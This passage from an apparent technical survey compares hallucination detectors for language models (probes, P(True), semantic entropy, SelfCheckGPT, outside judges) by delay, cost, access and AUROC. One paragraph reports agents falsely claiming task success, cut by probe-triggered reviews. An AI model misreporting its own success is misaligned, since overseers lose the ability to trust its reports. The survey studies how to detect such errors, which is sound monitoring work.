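| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
| Verbalised confidence | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| P(True) | 68.3 | 173.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 224.3 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 224.3 | 443.8 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 224.3 | 452.9 |

The time a check takes depends mostly on how many extra tokens the model writes. P(True) and verbalised confidence both make one extra call, but P(True) took 16 times as long as verbalised confidence because the benchmark let the model write 68 tokens. An operator could make P(True) much faster by leaving out this text, which it doesn't need. Rathmayr and colleagues got a yes-or-no probability from a 3-billion-parameter model in 41 milliseconds.

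The figure for the semantic entropy probe includes the sampling needed to train it. Once trained, the probe scored an answer in under a millisecond. Training takes up nearly all the time when there are only 100 answers to check, so the average time per answer falls as the operator checks more answers.

### Checking before, during or after display

A check with many calls doesn't have to cause a long delay. The timings above imply about 20 milliseconds per token for the sampling methods, so a 200-token answer would take about 4 seconds. Sampling needs only the question, so ten samples can be written alongside the answer and finish at about the same time, rather than taking 40 seconds one after another. SelfCheckGPT's 80 judgments can then run in parallel too. Given enough computing capacity, the user might wait less than a second longer for a check that costs 100 times as much as a direct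 verdict.

A direct judge can't start until at least part of the answer has been written. A one-word verdict comes quickly, but 500 tokens of reasoning would add 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second. A two-stage check that calls a second model only for uncertain cases saves money, but those cases take longer because the second model has to wait for the first stage to finish.

Probes can give a warning before the model writes anything. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes could predict semantic entropy from the last token of the question, only slightly less accurately than from the finished answer. A system could then search for a source or pass the question to a stronger model without first paying for a bad answer. A judge can't warn this early because it needs an answer to assess, although a model can predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly.

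Many chat systems display text as the model writes it. A probe can score each token before it appears, while a judge must wait at least until the end of a sentence. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B when any token's score passed a threshold, and to replace the answer with an admission that it didn't know. On SimpleQA, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%. But out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from about 21 to 10, and wrong answers from about 55 to 9. This could suit a medical reference tool, but users of a general assistant might object to losing half of the right answers.

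If the system holds back the answer until a check finishes, the user sees nothing unchecked but has to wait for both the answer and the check. Showing the answer first and adding a warning later avoids the extra wait, but the user may already have acted on the answer. Delay matters less for work such as summarising documents overnight, where an operator can choose a check by cost and accuracy alone.

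Checks can also be used during long agent tasks, which have many steps at which to intervene. Xu and colleagues used a probe to calculate a risk score at each step and told the agent to review its work when the score was high. This reduced false reports of success by an average of 41%. Each score took less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a call to a judge took one to three seconds.

### What does a probe require?

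Ordinary probes need access to a model's weights, so they can't be used on closed commercial models. An operator can still sample a closed model's answers, or use its token probabilities if the provider returns them. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 such methods on GPT-5.4, and the best method for each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. An operator can also ask a language model to judge the answer directly, or have a second model with accessible weights read the answer and probe that model's internal states.

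Labels can be the largest expense. For Obeso and colleagues, labeling each long answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. At that price, the roughly 22,000 long answers they used for training would cost about $15,400. But a smaller set can be enough. For three of their models, they trained probes on 2,000 answers each, which would cost $1,400 per model to label. The versions with adapters reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on long factual answers. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, training on only 20 problems gave an AUROC of 0.956, but the right answers to such problems are easier to establish.

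The labelled answers used to train a probe should resemble the answers that the operator wants to check. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short ones as probes trained on short answers. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained on them had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

An operator who changes the target model needs a new probe, because the old weights don't fit the new model's activations, but can reuse the labelled answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B performed almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Training a probe with adapters for Llama-3.1-8B took under two hours on one graphics card. A change in numerical precision can also reduce a probe's accuracy. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally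 ran a model at a different precision from the one used in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

A probe on a separate observer model doesn't need retraining for each target model. When Rathmayr and colleagues left a target's answers out of the training data, AUROC fell by only about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues also found that their probes could check other models' answers, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. As with prompted judges, probes on larger models did better, and larger models' answers were harder to check. Probes on different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so switching from judges to probes doesn't remove shared errors.

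The final table compares the main options for the eight-sentence answer. The delays assume independent calls run at the same time. Unless the table gives another source, the AUROCs are ranges across four models on *OpenHalDet*'s question-answering tests. Figures from different tests are not directly comparable.

| Check | Access to the target | Extra work per answer | Delay after the answer | Labels for training | Typical AUROC |
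|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | Almost none | None | 0.67–0.76 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One pass | Well under a second | None | 0.68–0.77 |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | One short call | Well under a second | None | 0.62–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Text | Ten answers, 80 comparisons | Short | None | 0.63–0.74 |
| Direct outside judge | Text | One call | Under a second, or several with reasoning | None | 0.79–0.84 for Qwen3-8B in Xiao and colleagues' tests |
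| Comparison with a second model's answers | Text | Ten answers from each model, 100 comparisons | Short | A few hundred to set thresholds | 0.07–0.10 above sampling alone in Xue and colleagues' tests |
| SAPLMA | Activations | Almost none | Almost none | Labelled answers for each target model | 0.74–0.81 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | Almost none | None, if it runs before the answer | No truth labels, but ten samples per training question | 0.65–0.81 |
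| Observer with a probe | Text | One pass through the observer | 0.06–0.2 seconds | About 15,000 answers | 0.88–0.89 with a source, in Rathmayr and colleagues' tests |
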